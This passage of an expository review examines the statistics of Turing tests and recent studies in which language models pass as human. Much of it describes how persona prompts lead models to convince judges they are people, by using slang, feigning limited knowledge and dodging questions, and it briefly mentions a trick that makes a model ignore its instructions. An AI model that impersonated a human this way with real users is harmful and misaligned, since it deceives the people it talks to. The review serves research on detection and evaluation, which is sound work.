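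Questions that the judge never asked are a harder problem. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes being indistinguishable to a particular judge from what it calls statistical indistinguishability. A machine is statistically indistinguishable from a person if, whatever the conversation so far, its possible replies have almost the same probabilities as the person's. If the total difference between the two sets of probabilities were small enough, even a perfect judge would do little better than guessing. But there are infinitely many possible conversations, and the paper accepts that there is no good way to test for this property. A fooling rate applies only to the judges in the test and the questions they asked.

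One safeguard against judges who are not trying is to include a system known to be poor. Jones and Bergen had pointed out that a witness that typed nothing could score 50 percent if the judges simply guessed. Under the preregistered plan for the 2024 test, GPT-4 would therefore pass only if ELIZA's rate was significantly below 50 percent and its own was not. ELIZA scored 22 percent, so the judges were paying at least some attention.

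However, a control that performs as poorly as ELIZA shows only that a test can detect a large difference. ELIZA's fooling rate was 28 points below the 50 percent expected by chance. If GPT-4's true rate had been 40 percent, a test with 100 judgements would have failed to detect the 10-point shortfall about half the time.

The researchers also noted that judges who thought GPT-4 was human were 73 percent confident on average, and argued that these judges were not guessing at random. Their confidence is some evidence that they had reasons for their answers, though people can be confident for bad reasons. When the witness was a real person, the more confident judges tended to be less accurate.

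The three-party study of 2026 shows how much can depend on the number of rounds. Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with and without a persona prompt, a set of instructions to play a particular human character. Without the prompt, it won 32 of 76 rounds against online workers, which was not significantly below chance. With student judges it won 18 of 65, which was significantly below chance. The online workers picked the person in 44 of their 76 rounds, so it would be odd to conclude that they could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person.

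An equivalence test requires evidence that the machine's true fooling rate is close to chance. The organisers first decide how large a difference from chance they are willing to ignore. For a three-party test, they might choose 10 points, so that any true rate between 40 and 60 percent counts as practically the same as chance. They then assume that the true rate is outside this range, and the machine passes only if the data rule out both a rate of 40 percent or less and a rate of 60 percent or more. In practice, the whole 90 percent interval around the observed rate must fall between 40 and 60 percent.

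This takes more data than most Turing tests have had. At 5 percent error and 80 percent power, the number of independent judgements is about:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 214

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing a machine to 5 percent. The 1.282 gives a machine whose true rate is exactly 50 percent a 90 percent chance of passing. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss, and the 0.10 is the 10-point margin. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the required sample size, to about 860.

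With 214 judgements, the observed rate has to be between about 46 and 54 percent. GPT-4's 54 out of 100 would not qualify, because its 90 percent interval runs from 46 to 62 percent.

In a two-party test, the organisers need to show that the fooling rate is close to the human pass rate rather than to 50 percent, or that d′ is close to zero. The GPT-4 witness that scored 49.7 percent in 855 games would easily pass a test of equivalence to 50 percent, but judges took real people for human 66 percent of the time.

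*BEAGLE* (2026), a paper about a system that imitates students' work, uses d′ in this way. Its 71 judges assessed real and artificial records of student work and were right 450 times out of 852, or 52.8 percent. They leaned toward answering "real", which they did for 62.6 percent of the real records and 56.8 percent of the artificial ones. These two rates give a d′ of 0.15, which fell within the margin of 0.3 in either direction that the researchers had set, with a p-value of 0.038.

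Passing an equivalence test is better evidence than a non-significant difference, but the strength of that evidence depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.3 in d′, an unbiased judge could still be right 56 percent of the time, and GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 in 2024 was just outside that margin. A generous margin can make an equivalence test as easy to pass as a Turing test with a low pass mark, so researchers should choose the margin before they see the data and explain why smaller differences don't matter.

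### Judges who answer more than once

The 71 people in the student-work test made about twelve judgements each. Their answers are probably not independent, because someone who is good at spotting artificial work will tend to be right repeatedly. The margin of error in *BEAGLE* is about what 852 separate people would give. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's successes would make the 852 judgements equivalent to about 550 independent ones. The p-value would then rise to about 0.08, and the system would no longer pass.

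The 2024 GPT-4 test avoided this problem by having each judge play once. In the 2026 study, each person judged four rounds but never judged the same kind of machine twice. The volunteers in 2023 could play as often as they liked, and they became more accurate with practice. Jones and Bergen allowed for differences between players when they measured this improvement. The overall rate from a website that allows repeat play therefore depends partly on how many experienced players visit.

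The same problem arises with the works in a finished-work test. If 1,000 readers judge the same five stories, their judgments are good evidence about those five but not much evidence about the next story the program writes. In the art-criticism study by Arita and colleagues, one of the five paintings pulled down the visitors' accuracy, a problem that more paintings might have fixed but more visitors would not have.

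An average can also hide a judge who reliably identifies the machine. Suppose 20 judges each play 20 three-party rounds. Nineteen of them guess, and the last is right every time. The machine will win about 190 of the 400 rounds, or 47.5 percent, and will comfortably pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. But a judge who was guessing would get all 20 rounds right only about once in a million attempts, so at least one judge can clearly tell the machine from a human.

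If every judge plays only once, a judge who is exceptionally good at spotting machines contributes a single correct answer and goes unnoticed. Organisers therefore need many judges for a reliable average, and several rounds from each judge to find the exceptional ones. The average is probably more useful when the concern is ordinary users mistaking a chatbot for a person. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can be detected at all should look for the best judge and find out what that judge noticed.

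### Is more than 50 percent a better pass?

Another way to avoid basing a pass on the failure to detect a difference is to require a win rate significantly above 50 percent. Jones and Bergen consider this a much stronger test of a machine's ability and a statistically more robust one, since it looks for a difference. GPT-4.5 met this standard with a persona prompt, winning 73 percent of its rounds. Jones and Bergen know of nobody who has made it a requirement for passing. Hayes and Ford came close when they misreported Turing as asking for a machine that would succeed 70 percent of the time.

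Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine can at best equal humans at being human, so it should never score above 50 percent. They see judges doing worse than chance as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment.

The researchers were criticising GPT-4's 54 percent in the 2024 test, which is a poor example because real people scored 67 percent in that two-party test, so GPT-4 had not outperformed them. In one of the researchers' own two-party tests, judges were right about a small language model in only 18 of 41 conversations, a fooling rate of 56 percent. The researchers regard that test as too easy, but its result would be hard to interpret anyway, because every witness was a machine and so there was no human pass rate for comparison.

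The argument is stronger for a three-party test, where a score above 50 percent means that judges chose the machine over a person more often than not. Working from an earlier version of the three-party study, Rahimov and colleagues list several possible faults. Participants alternated between judging and being witnesses, which may have confused them. They received no bonus for correct answers. A judge who spotted a machine in one round might also wrongly expect the next machine to behave the same way. ELIZA's success looked suspicious too, since about a quarter of the judges picked the 1960s chatbot over a person.

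Some of those judges may well have been careless. If all of ELIZA's wins came from judges who guessed at random, about 46 percent of its judges were guessing. But random guessing moves every score toward 50 percent, so it cannot raise one to 73 percent. To produce that score, judges must have repeatedly made the same mistake, perhaps because they had a wrong idea of how people write in a chat window. Judges who misunderstood the rules and picked the machine on purpose could also have produced it, if there were enough of them, but they would presumably have picked ELIZA as well.

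A score above 50 percent can come from a sound experiment, but it doesn't mean the machine is harder to tell apart from a person than one that scores 50 percent. Judges who choose the machine as the human 73 percent of the time can tell the two apart but mislabel them. If they reversed every verdict, they would be right 73 percent of the time. The machine would fail an equivalence test, as would one chosen 27 percent of the time. The high score is strong evidence that the machine can persuade people it is human, which may be what someone worried about impersonation wants to know.

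Rahimov and colleagues also ran a five-minute, three-party test with clearer roles. It used a quiz to screen out inattentive participants and paid the judge and the human witness a bonus if the judge was right. The same small model, instructed to act human, won only 9 of 31 rounds. The longer chats, the bonus and the direct comparison were all changes from their two-party test, so it is unclear which helped the judges most. The model was also far weaker than GPT-4.5, so the result does not show whether GPT-4.5's 73 percent would hold under the same changes.

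### Humans who fail

Hayes and Ford also objected that the three-party test makes the judge call one of the two players a machine in every round. If both players are human, or equally humanlike, half of the players will lose. Hayes and Ford concluded that half the human population would fail, so whatever the test measures cannot be characteristic of humanity.

Part of this paradox comes from treating one lost round as a failed test. If two equally convincing people played each other 100 times, each would win about 50 rounds, and both would meet a 50 percent pass mark. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025), similarly argues that a single failure is not evidence of anything, since one player always loses.

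But some people would lose much more often than others. Hayes and Ford mention a woman in the Loebner contest whom judges took for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs of information. Kabbach replies that the test measures normality, not humanity as such. Judges pick whichever witness seems more normal to them, and their ideas of normal differ. Kabbach cites a 2011 discussion on a programmers' website in which one user proposed catching machines with a casual remark about September 11th, which a human would understand. Another user replied that most people on Earth would not get the reference.

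This is why Kabbach thinks the verdict has to come from many judges. Turing wrote of "an average interrogator", which readers usually take to mean an ordinary person with no expert knowledge of machines. Kabbach thinks it can also mean a statistical average of many people's judgements, just as astronomers average several measurements of a star's position to reduce error. One judge may have strange ideas about how people talk, but these should matter less in a large group.

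The reply explains how a real person can fail the test without giving us reason to doubt that they are human. It also fits the rather low human pass rates in two-party tests. The 2024 researchers suggest that people were easy to recognise when machines performed poorly, and that judges now mistake more people for machines because they expect machines to write well. If they are right, the human pass rate can fall without any change in how people behave.

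But averaging removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If most judges wrongly believe that people don't write in polished paragraphs, adding more judges will make the result more precise without removing that error. Kabbach accepts that the average depends on who the judges are, and warns that a group from rich Western countries may treat its own habits as normal human behaviour. Such judges could then keep rating a machine that has learned those habits as more human than a person from elsewhere, however many of them took part.

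## Live conversation tests of language models

The strongest evidence that a language model can pass a Turing test comes from a three-party study that Jones and Bergen released in 2025 and published in May 2026. In the study, 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

Players could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. A typical conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes, so the judge saw only about four replies from each witness.

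The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen ran the first two with and without a persona prompt. The table shows how often judges picked each machine over the person, including in a later 15-minute test.

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups | 15-minute test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
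| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Students and online workers both picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa averaged 56 percent across the two groups. Online workers preferred it to the person in almost two thirds of rounds, significantly more than half, while students did so in slightly under half. Jones and Bergen count both models as having passed because judges did not do significantly better than chance against either.

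Like GPT-4.5, LLaMa would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, though only narrowly, because the 90 percent interval around its average runs from 51 to 61 percent. Both models fail because their scores are too high, so the overall results give no sign that judges could identify the machine.

The students did better than the online workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suspect that the students drew on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang and where to eat lunch on campus. The students still mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human, over a fellow student, in 69 percent of rounds.

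### The shy 19-year-old

Jones and Bergen gave even the models without a persona a detailed prompt. It explained that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. It also contained the human players' instructions, details of the chat window, news from after the model's training, and facts that the other players would know, such as the rate of pay or the current psychology courses. It did not explain how a person would behave.

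The persona prompt told the language models to play an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. It called for short replies, little punctuation and limited knowledge. The software also delayed the machines' messages according to their length, to imitate a person reading and typing. Every machine had these delays, including ELIZA, so they cannot explain the difference the persona made.

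Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts with seven models. They then tested it again in the main study, which guards against relying on a score that was high only by chance.

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 percent and LLaMa's from 38 to 56 percent. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o, tested only without the persona, won 21 percent of the time, about as badly as ELIZA. In an earlier two-party test, judges took GPT-4o for human 77 percent of the time when it played a persona, so its low score here probably reflects the prompt more than the model.

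The character may work partly because it gives the witness an excuse for not knowing things. A language model can answer questions on nearly any subject, which few people can, and some judges treat wide knowledge as suspicious. Their suspicion is reasonable, since judges who called a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate in the study. A model therefore has to seem much less knowledgeable than it is. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying their knowledge.

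The prompt has such a large effect that the person who wrote it, rather than the model, might deserve the credit for passing the test. Jones and Bergen think the credit belongs to the models. Every program needs instructions of some kind, they argue, and people also wrote the rules that ELIZA follows. A model with no prompt would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave as the prompted models do without needing a prompt.

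This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says the pass doesn't count. But the result comes from a particular combination of model and prompt, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they do not know how much it depends on the exact prompt. They also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be worth testing, because it would separate the appeal of the character from the model's skill in playing it.

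### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk about things like the witness's day or job in 61 percent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half. In 19 percent, they asked outright whether the witness was human. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, though Turing had imagined questions of this kind, such as a chess problem and a sum.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a well-known trick for making a model ignore its instructions, and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models have learned from the many written accounts of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Few judges tried the first two approaches, however, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so it is unclear whether the approaches helped.

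When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27 percent), such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed (23 percent). Many reported only a feeling. Judges tended to be right when they cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back.

### Why some judges chose ELIZA

ELIZA uses rules, not a language model, to pick out keywords and often turn the user's own words back into a question. Judges still chose it as the human over a real person in 23 percent of rounds.

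Some of the judges who took ELIZA for a human gave reasons, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of these choices. One thought the witness was human because it was sarcastic, and another did not think an AI would be so rude. They apparently expected a machine to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA was neither. Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare a witness with their idea of an AI as well as their idea of a person. If so, ELIZA's score could change as people's experience of chatbots changes, even though the program stays the same.

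In the five-minute games, judges who spent longer with ELIZA were less likely to identify the human. This may be because judges who recognised the program at once could give their verdict and leave. When Jones and Bergen later made everyone stay for 15 minutes, ELIZA's win rate was only 17 percent.

### Fifteen minutes

Five minutes is longer than the two-minute chats in Human or Not, a 2023 online game. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played the game and identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time, or 60 percent when it was a bot. But five minutes may still be too short for a judge to find a machine's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute test with 205 online workers, who played 396 games. The typical conversation had 22 messages, almost three times as many as before. OpenAI had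 withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 59 percent of its rounds, marginally above chance, and LLaMa won 56 percent. Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier passes did not depend on time pressure.

The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. LLaMa and ELIZA took part in both tests. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 to 56 percent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17 percent, though either drop could be due to chance. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 with the same kind of judges, but both the model and the time limit had changed. Jones and Bergen think a test of an hour or more might be more demanding, and Kurzweil's wager requires two hours with each witness.

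### A pass in Finnish

These games were all in English with participants in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. Before collecting data, they registered their prediction that judges would beat chance and set the rule that the model would pass if the judges' final verdicts did not differ significantly from guessing.

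Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026, each judging one game against ChatGPT 5.2. The judge typed a question to both a person and the model, and the two answers appeared on the screen together. This made them easy to compare but removed typing speed as a clue. The software also gave the model the length of the person's answer so that it could write about the same amount. Segersven and Henttonen accept that this may have helped the model, though it also stopped judges from spotting the model merely because it wrote too much.

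Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. Everyone was also answering another judge's questions during the game.

At the end, 17 judges were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three, who gave the lowest confidence rating, as undecided. The model therefore passed, but 36 verdicts are weak evidence. If each undecided judge counts as half right, the 95 percent interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35 to 68 percent.

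The judges also gave 178 verdicts, one after each question, and these are more informative. Averaged by judge, their accuracy was just under 50 percent, with a 90 percent interval of about 41 to 56. That interval would narrowly pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa would pass the same test on the San Diego results.

The Finnish judges often went wrong because they trusted colloquial language. Sixteen of them cited it as a sign of a human, in a total of 23 verdicts, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. Segersven and Henttonen describe a judge who asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One answer was a general reassurance with a missing comma and a casual verb form. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because of its style.

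In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language was the most reliable clue because outsiders rarely master a group's way of talking. In this test, the model had mastered it, which the judges did not expect. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life, or relied on what they knew about language models.

The Finnish test is also relevant to who deserves credit for a persona. Bergen told UC San Diego that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what this would take. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a character for it themselves.

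The model proposed a Finn aged between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and occasionally dodges a question. It also advised against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. Jones and Bergen had arrived at much the same approach by trial and error. The model produced it simply on request, though it may have learned it from published accounts of earlier tests.

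### Voices and group chats

Spoken conversation has been much harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded 28 people talking with the systems in a studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Another 397 people then listened to recordings online and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, giving 2,968 verdicts in total. These listeners could not ask questions, so the test was closer to a finished-work test than a live one.

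Judges took the nine systems for human between 7 and 31 percent of the time. They took real people for human in 87 percent of the English recordings and 70 percent of the Chinese ones. Human judges were right about 73 percent of the time on the recordings that Li and colleagues used to compare them with AI judges. They recognised 70 percent of the humans and mistook the speech systems for human in 16 percent of cases, which gives a d′ of about 1.5, compared with about 1.2 for ELIZA in the 2024 text test. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but listeners seem to have found these systems at least as easy to recognise as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

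The systems failed despite some help. The researchers removed recordings where a system revealed it was an AI, and they evened out the pauses. They also left out many human conversations that contained interruptions, which the machines could not imitate. In some recordings the system played a role, such as the speaker's mother discussing an exam grade.

Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities to find out what made the machines recognisable. The systems came close to human speakers in logic and in remembering what had already been said. But their rhythm was too regular, they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and they often stressed the wrong words. They also agreed, apologised and gave thanks too readily.

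Turing had the players type so that their voices would not count, which now looks like a large advantage for the machine. A text model can seem casual by dropping a comma, but a speaking system also has to get its timing, emphasis and emotion right. The speaking systems' problems probably went beyond sound, though. Li and colleagues also had speech software read scripted dialogues aloud, and these recordings fooled judges 36 percent of the time, more often than most of the nine systems did. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

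Models can also fail the test in typed conversation. Di Maio and colleagues put people and models together in three-minute group chats of four and asked everyone to name the humans. The 17 human participants scored 72 percent. The models were small ones that anyone can download, and they wrote too much. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as the people did, and their messages were more than three times as long as the people's average of 5.3 words.

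The 72 percent is difficult to interpret. Half of the players whom people labelled human were machines, and people missed about a third of the real humans. If the score counts each label separately, someone who called every player a machine would also have been right about 72 percent of the time. Di Maio and colleagues describe a stricter rule that counts an answer as correct only if it names all the humans in the room and nobody else. A score of 72 percent would be excellent by that rule, but it is hard to reconcile with so many wrong labels.

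### Impersonating someone the judge knows

Strangers cannot check whether an invented character, such as a shy 19-year-old, exists. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 paper on AI copies of people, points out that passing the test as such a character shows only a general likeness to humans, as judged by strangers over a few minutes. It doesn't show that a machine could pass for a particular person.

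Wellyanto and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate Wellyanto in their Personal Imitation Game. They gave the model a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test and notes on Wellyanto's writing style. For each reply, the software also searched an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of chats and added the 50 most relevant passages to the prompt.

The judges were 20 of Wellyanto's friends, who had known him for between 2 and 13 years. They had up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so they could not just ask about shared memories. In ten rounds the machine competed against another friend also pretending to be Wellyanto, and judges chose the machine in seven. In 20 rounds it competed against Wellyanto himself, and judges again chose it in seven.

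Neither result differs significantly from chance, and both samples are tiny. The 95 percent interval for the machine's 35 percent against the real Wellyanto runs from 18 to 57 percent, so the machine may be nearly indistinguishable from him or easy to tell apart from him. Wellyanto was also answering two judges at once in those rounds, which may have made him seem less like himself.

This study allows something close to the comparison in Turing's opening section, which judges the machine against a human impersonator's success. In an earlier set of 30 all-human rounds, people pretending to be a friend fooled the judge 13 times, or 43 percent of the time. The machine's rate was a little lower, at 35 percent, but a gap of that size could easily be luck. The comparison is also only rough because the human players were imitating different people.

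The friends thought they were choosing between two people, so they had no reason to look for signs of an AI. When the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected one. Exaggeration tended to give the machine away. It used too many emojis, and one judge noticed that it had opened three messages with "Yo bruh". It also let an insult pass that the real Wellyanto, according to a friend, would have challenged.

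Nobody knows how often a fictional 19-year-old normally says anything, so a model playing one has no known habits to exaggerate. This is probably one reason GPT-4.5 could win 73 percent of its rounds against strangers, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was also an older model.

### Models without a live test

ChatGPT 5.2, from the Finnish study, appears to be the newest model used as a witness in a published live test. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a live test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon.

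Researchers have used some newer models as judges instead. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), models read pairs of dialogues and had to say which was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 76 percent. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) likewise tests whether GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can tell human from machine writing, not whether they can pass for human in conversation.

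A model that recognises machine writing might be better at avoiding the signs of it, but none of these studies tested that. Newer models would probably pass with a good persona prompt, given how well GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 did. Their win rates are harder to predict, because general ability has not predicted them well so far. GPT-4.5 without a persona did little better than ELIZA, and GPT-5 with a persona scored lower than GPT-4.5 with one.

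## How the choice of judge changes the result

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a judge might be unable to tell a machine's answers from a person's. In what the paper calls a failure of encoding, the machine's answers carry no trace of their source, so no judge could do better than guess. In a failure of readout, the trace is there but the judge misses it. Suppose a story generator uses the word "amber" in nearly every story and readers still can't pick out its work. This is a failure of readout, because anyone who knew about the word could identify the stories easily.

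An ordinary Turing test doesn't distinguish the two, because both produce a fooling rate near chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore had people, language models and a simple statistical model judge the same answers.

The answers came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands what other people are thinking. Each story involves something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding, and is followed by a question about one of the characters. The researchers kept only correct answers, so judges could not recognise a source by its mistakes. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same question, then asked half the judges to pick the human's answer and the other half to pick the machine's. The 3,824 participants each judged one pair.

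The table shows the judges' sensitivity (d′), which is zero when they cannot tell the sources apart. In each column, the AI judge is the model that wrote the machine answers.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| People picking the machine's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| AI judge picking the machine's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
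| AI judge picking the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues leave out the √2 adjustment for choosing between two items, so these values are about 40 percent higher than the three-party formula would give. People asked to pick the machine's answer were right about three quarters of the time with GPT-4 and about 65 percent with GPT-5. People asked to pick the human's answer did worse, falling from a little over 70 percent to about 55. With only two answers, the tasks are logically the same, and it is unclear why people found picking the human's answer harder.

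GPT-5 judged much more accurately than people did, at roughly 85 to 90 percent. GPT-4 was a poor judge because it tended to choose the longer answer, whichever source it was asked to identify, so it usually mistook its own answers for human ones.

For the statistical model, the researchers measured 12 features of each answer, including its length, typos, punctuation and repetition. The model learned from labelled pairs how to weigh these features. It then identified the source correctly in about 98 percent of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5 percent with GPT-5.

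GPT-5's answers were therefore somewhat closer to people's, but most of the trace remained. GPT-4 had written longer answers than people did, while GPT-5's were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. The human judges made little use of punctuation and typos and still relied on length, which no longer helped. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people had learned to use length as a clue with older models and had not updated it.

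### Indistinguishable to whom?

When people tried to pick the human's answer over GPT-5's, they did so badly that their results would probably pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. By that standard, GPT-5's answers were indistinguishable from people's, but a formula based on features such as typos and punctuation marks could correctly sort more than nine in ten pairs. Calling a machine's output "indistinguishable" is therefore incomplete without saying which judge could not distinguish it.

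A judge's success proves that a trace exists, but a judge's failure is much weaker evidence that none does, because another judge might look at something else. The same is true of the statistical model. Its 12 features came from judges' explanations of their choices, so it could not have detected a clue that nobody had thought of.

The 92.5 percent figure also comes from fairly easy conditions. The researchers did not tell GPT-5 to imitate a person, and a prompt asking for a few typos might have removed one of the best clues. The statistical model had also learned from labelled examples, which the people never saw.

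### Short training and long habit

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether teaching people what to look for helps them spot clues they would otherwise miss, using models that are now very old. Before any training, 780 online workers each read five passages from stories, news articles or recipes and said whether a person or a machine had written them. The workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9 percent when it was GPT-3.

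Workers in the GPT-3 groups called about two thirds of the passages human, and their reasons often contradicted one another. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. Many underestimated what machines could do. One worker, commenting on a story GPT-3 had written about a pirate, thought a machine would not understand why a pirate might want to be at home with his wife and son.

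Another 1,170 workers received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's passages. Accuracy was 52 percent after written advice, 55 percent after three practice passages with the correct answers, and 53 percent after three practice pairs. Only the practice passages made a significant difference overall, and they made none for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After the practice passages, half of the workers' reasons concerned content, compared with a quarter before, but reading for content did not make them much more accurate.

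Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they told judges after each practice round whether their answers were right. The judges improved slightly, but not significantly.

People who use language models regularly can do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as written by a human or a machine. The machine articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five of the annotators often used such models for writing but had received no special training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. The group beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased machine articles or altered them to seem more human.

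A majority vote of five readers is more accurate than one reader, so each of them could have been less accurate than the group. If their errors were independent, five people who were each right 93 percent of the time would do about as well together. That is still far higher than the workers scored in 2021. Habit may not explain all of the difference, because Russell and colleagues' judges read articles, while Clark and colleagues cut their passages off soon after 100 words.

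Frequent chatbot use has helped judges less in other tests. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, and they relied on punctuation and typos instead of length. But they had no advantage at picking out the human's answer, or in either task with GPT-4. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, according to *Inverse Turing Bench*, judges' accuracy had no consistent relationship with how often they used chatbots or how much they said they knew about language models.

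A likely reason is that frequent users have learned how chatbots write by default. This helps them recognize an article written in that style, but it helps much less in a chat with a model playing a shy teenager. The judges in the three-party test also saw only a few short replies from each witness, so they had less text to search for writing habits.

Professional knowledge may also help. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the machine answers than other people did. The experts recognised human answers about as well as everyone else, so they were not simply labelling more answers as machine-made.

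### Why results for AI judges conflict

*Inverse Turing Bench* gave AI judges 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party test. The human judges who held these conversations had correctly picked the human in 54.6 percent of the pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89.4 percent of the time when it received only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored in the high seventies, while some smaller or older models did no better than chance. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance, at 40 percent.

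*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reports a very different result, in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants in 98 tests.

The conflict may come partly from what the judges were asked. The models in *Inverse Turing Bench* had to choose one of two conversations, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. A judge who only has to name any machines it notices can miss almost all of them by assuming that everyone is human. If most of the 98 tests contained a machine, random guessing would have caught dozens, so catching only three suggests that the chatbots were strongly biased toward answering "human". They might have done better with a forced choice.

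Even the same judge scores differently in the two designs. GPTZero was right about 77 percent of the time when it classified witnesses one by one, and 89 percent when it compared two. We would expect most of this gain from comparison alone.

The prompt given to the witness also affects the result. When the witness had no persona, Opus 4.6 was right 96 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 93 percent of the time. When the witness had a persona, their accuracy fell to 59 and 58 percent. The human judges' accuracy fell from 69 to 40 percent on the same conversations, so a prompt written to fool people also worked on language models. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a persona changes the content of the text and how casual it is but leaves much of the statistical pattern in place.

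GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Anyone who follows the conversation can recognize ELIZA by its stock replies, but those replies don't have the statistical pattern of a language model. *Inverse Turing Bench* describes GPTZero as more of a language-model detector than an AI detector.

A judge may also have an advantage over older witnesses. The best AI judges came out later than the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' writing, so their scores might be lower against a new model. A judge does not always need to be newer, since GPT-5 did well when judging its own answers in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but those answers were not disguised by a persona.

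An AI judge's explanations can be less reliable than its verdicts. GPT-5 wrote that greater detail and a more analytical tone were signs of a machine, but it treated both as signs of a person when making its choices. People's accounts of their own reasoning matched their choices better. Organisers who want to know which clues identified a machine should check an AI judge's reasons against its decisions.

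### People and classifiers on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared human and AI judges across a wider range of tasks in their October 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It included 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Three tasks used language: captions for photographs, one-word associations and conversations. The other three used vision. People and machines named the main colour in a picture, listed three objects in it, or produced a sequence of eye movements across it.

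Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to separate two groups. The table shows how often each kind of judge recognised human and machine answers. The classifier figures for the vision tasks come from an earlier version of the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the figure for word associations comes from the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*.

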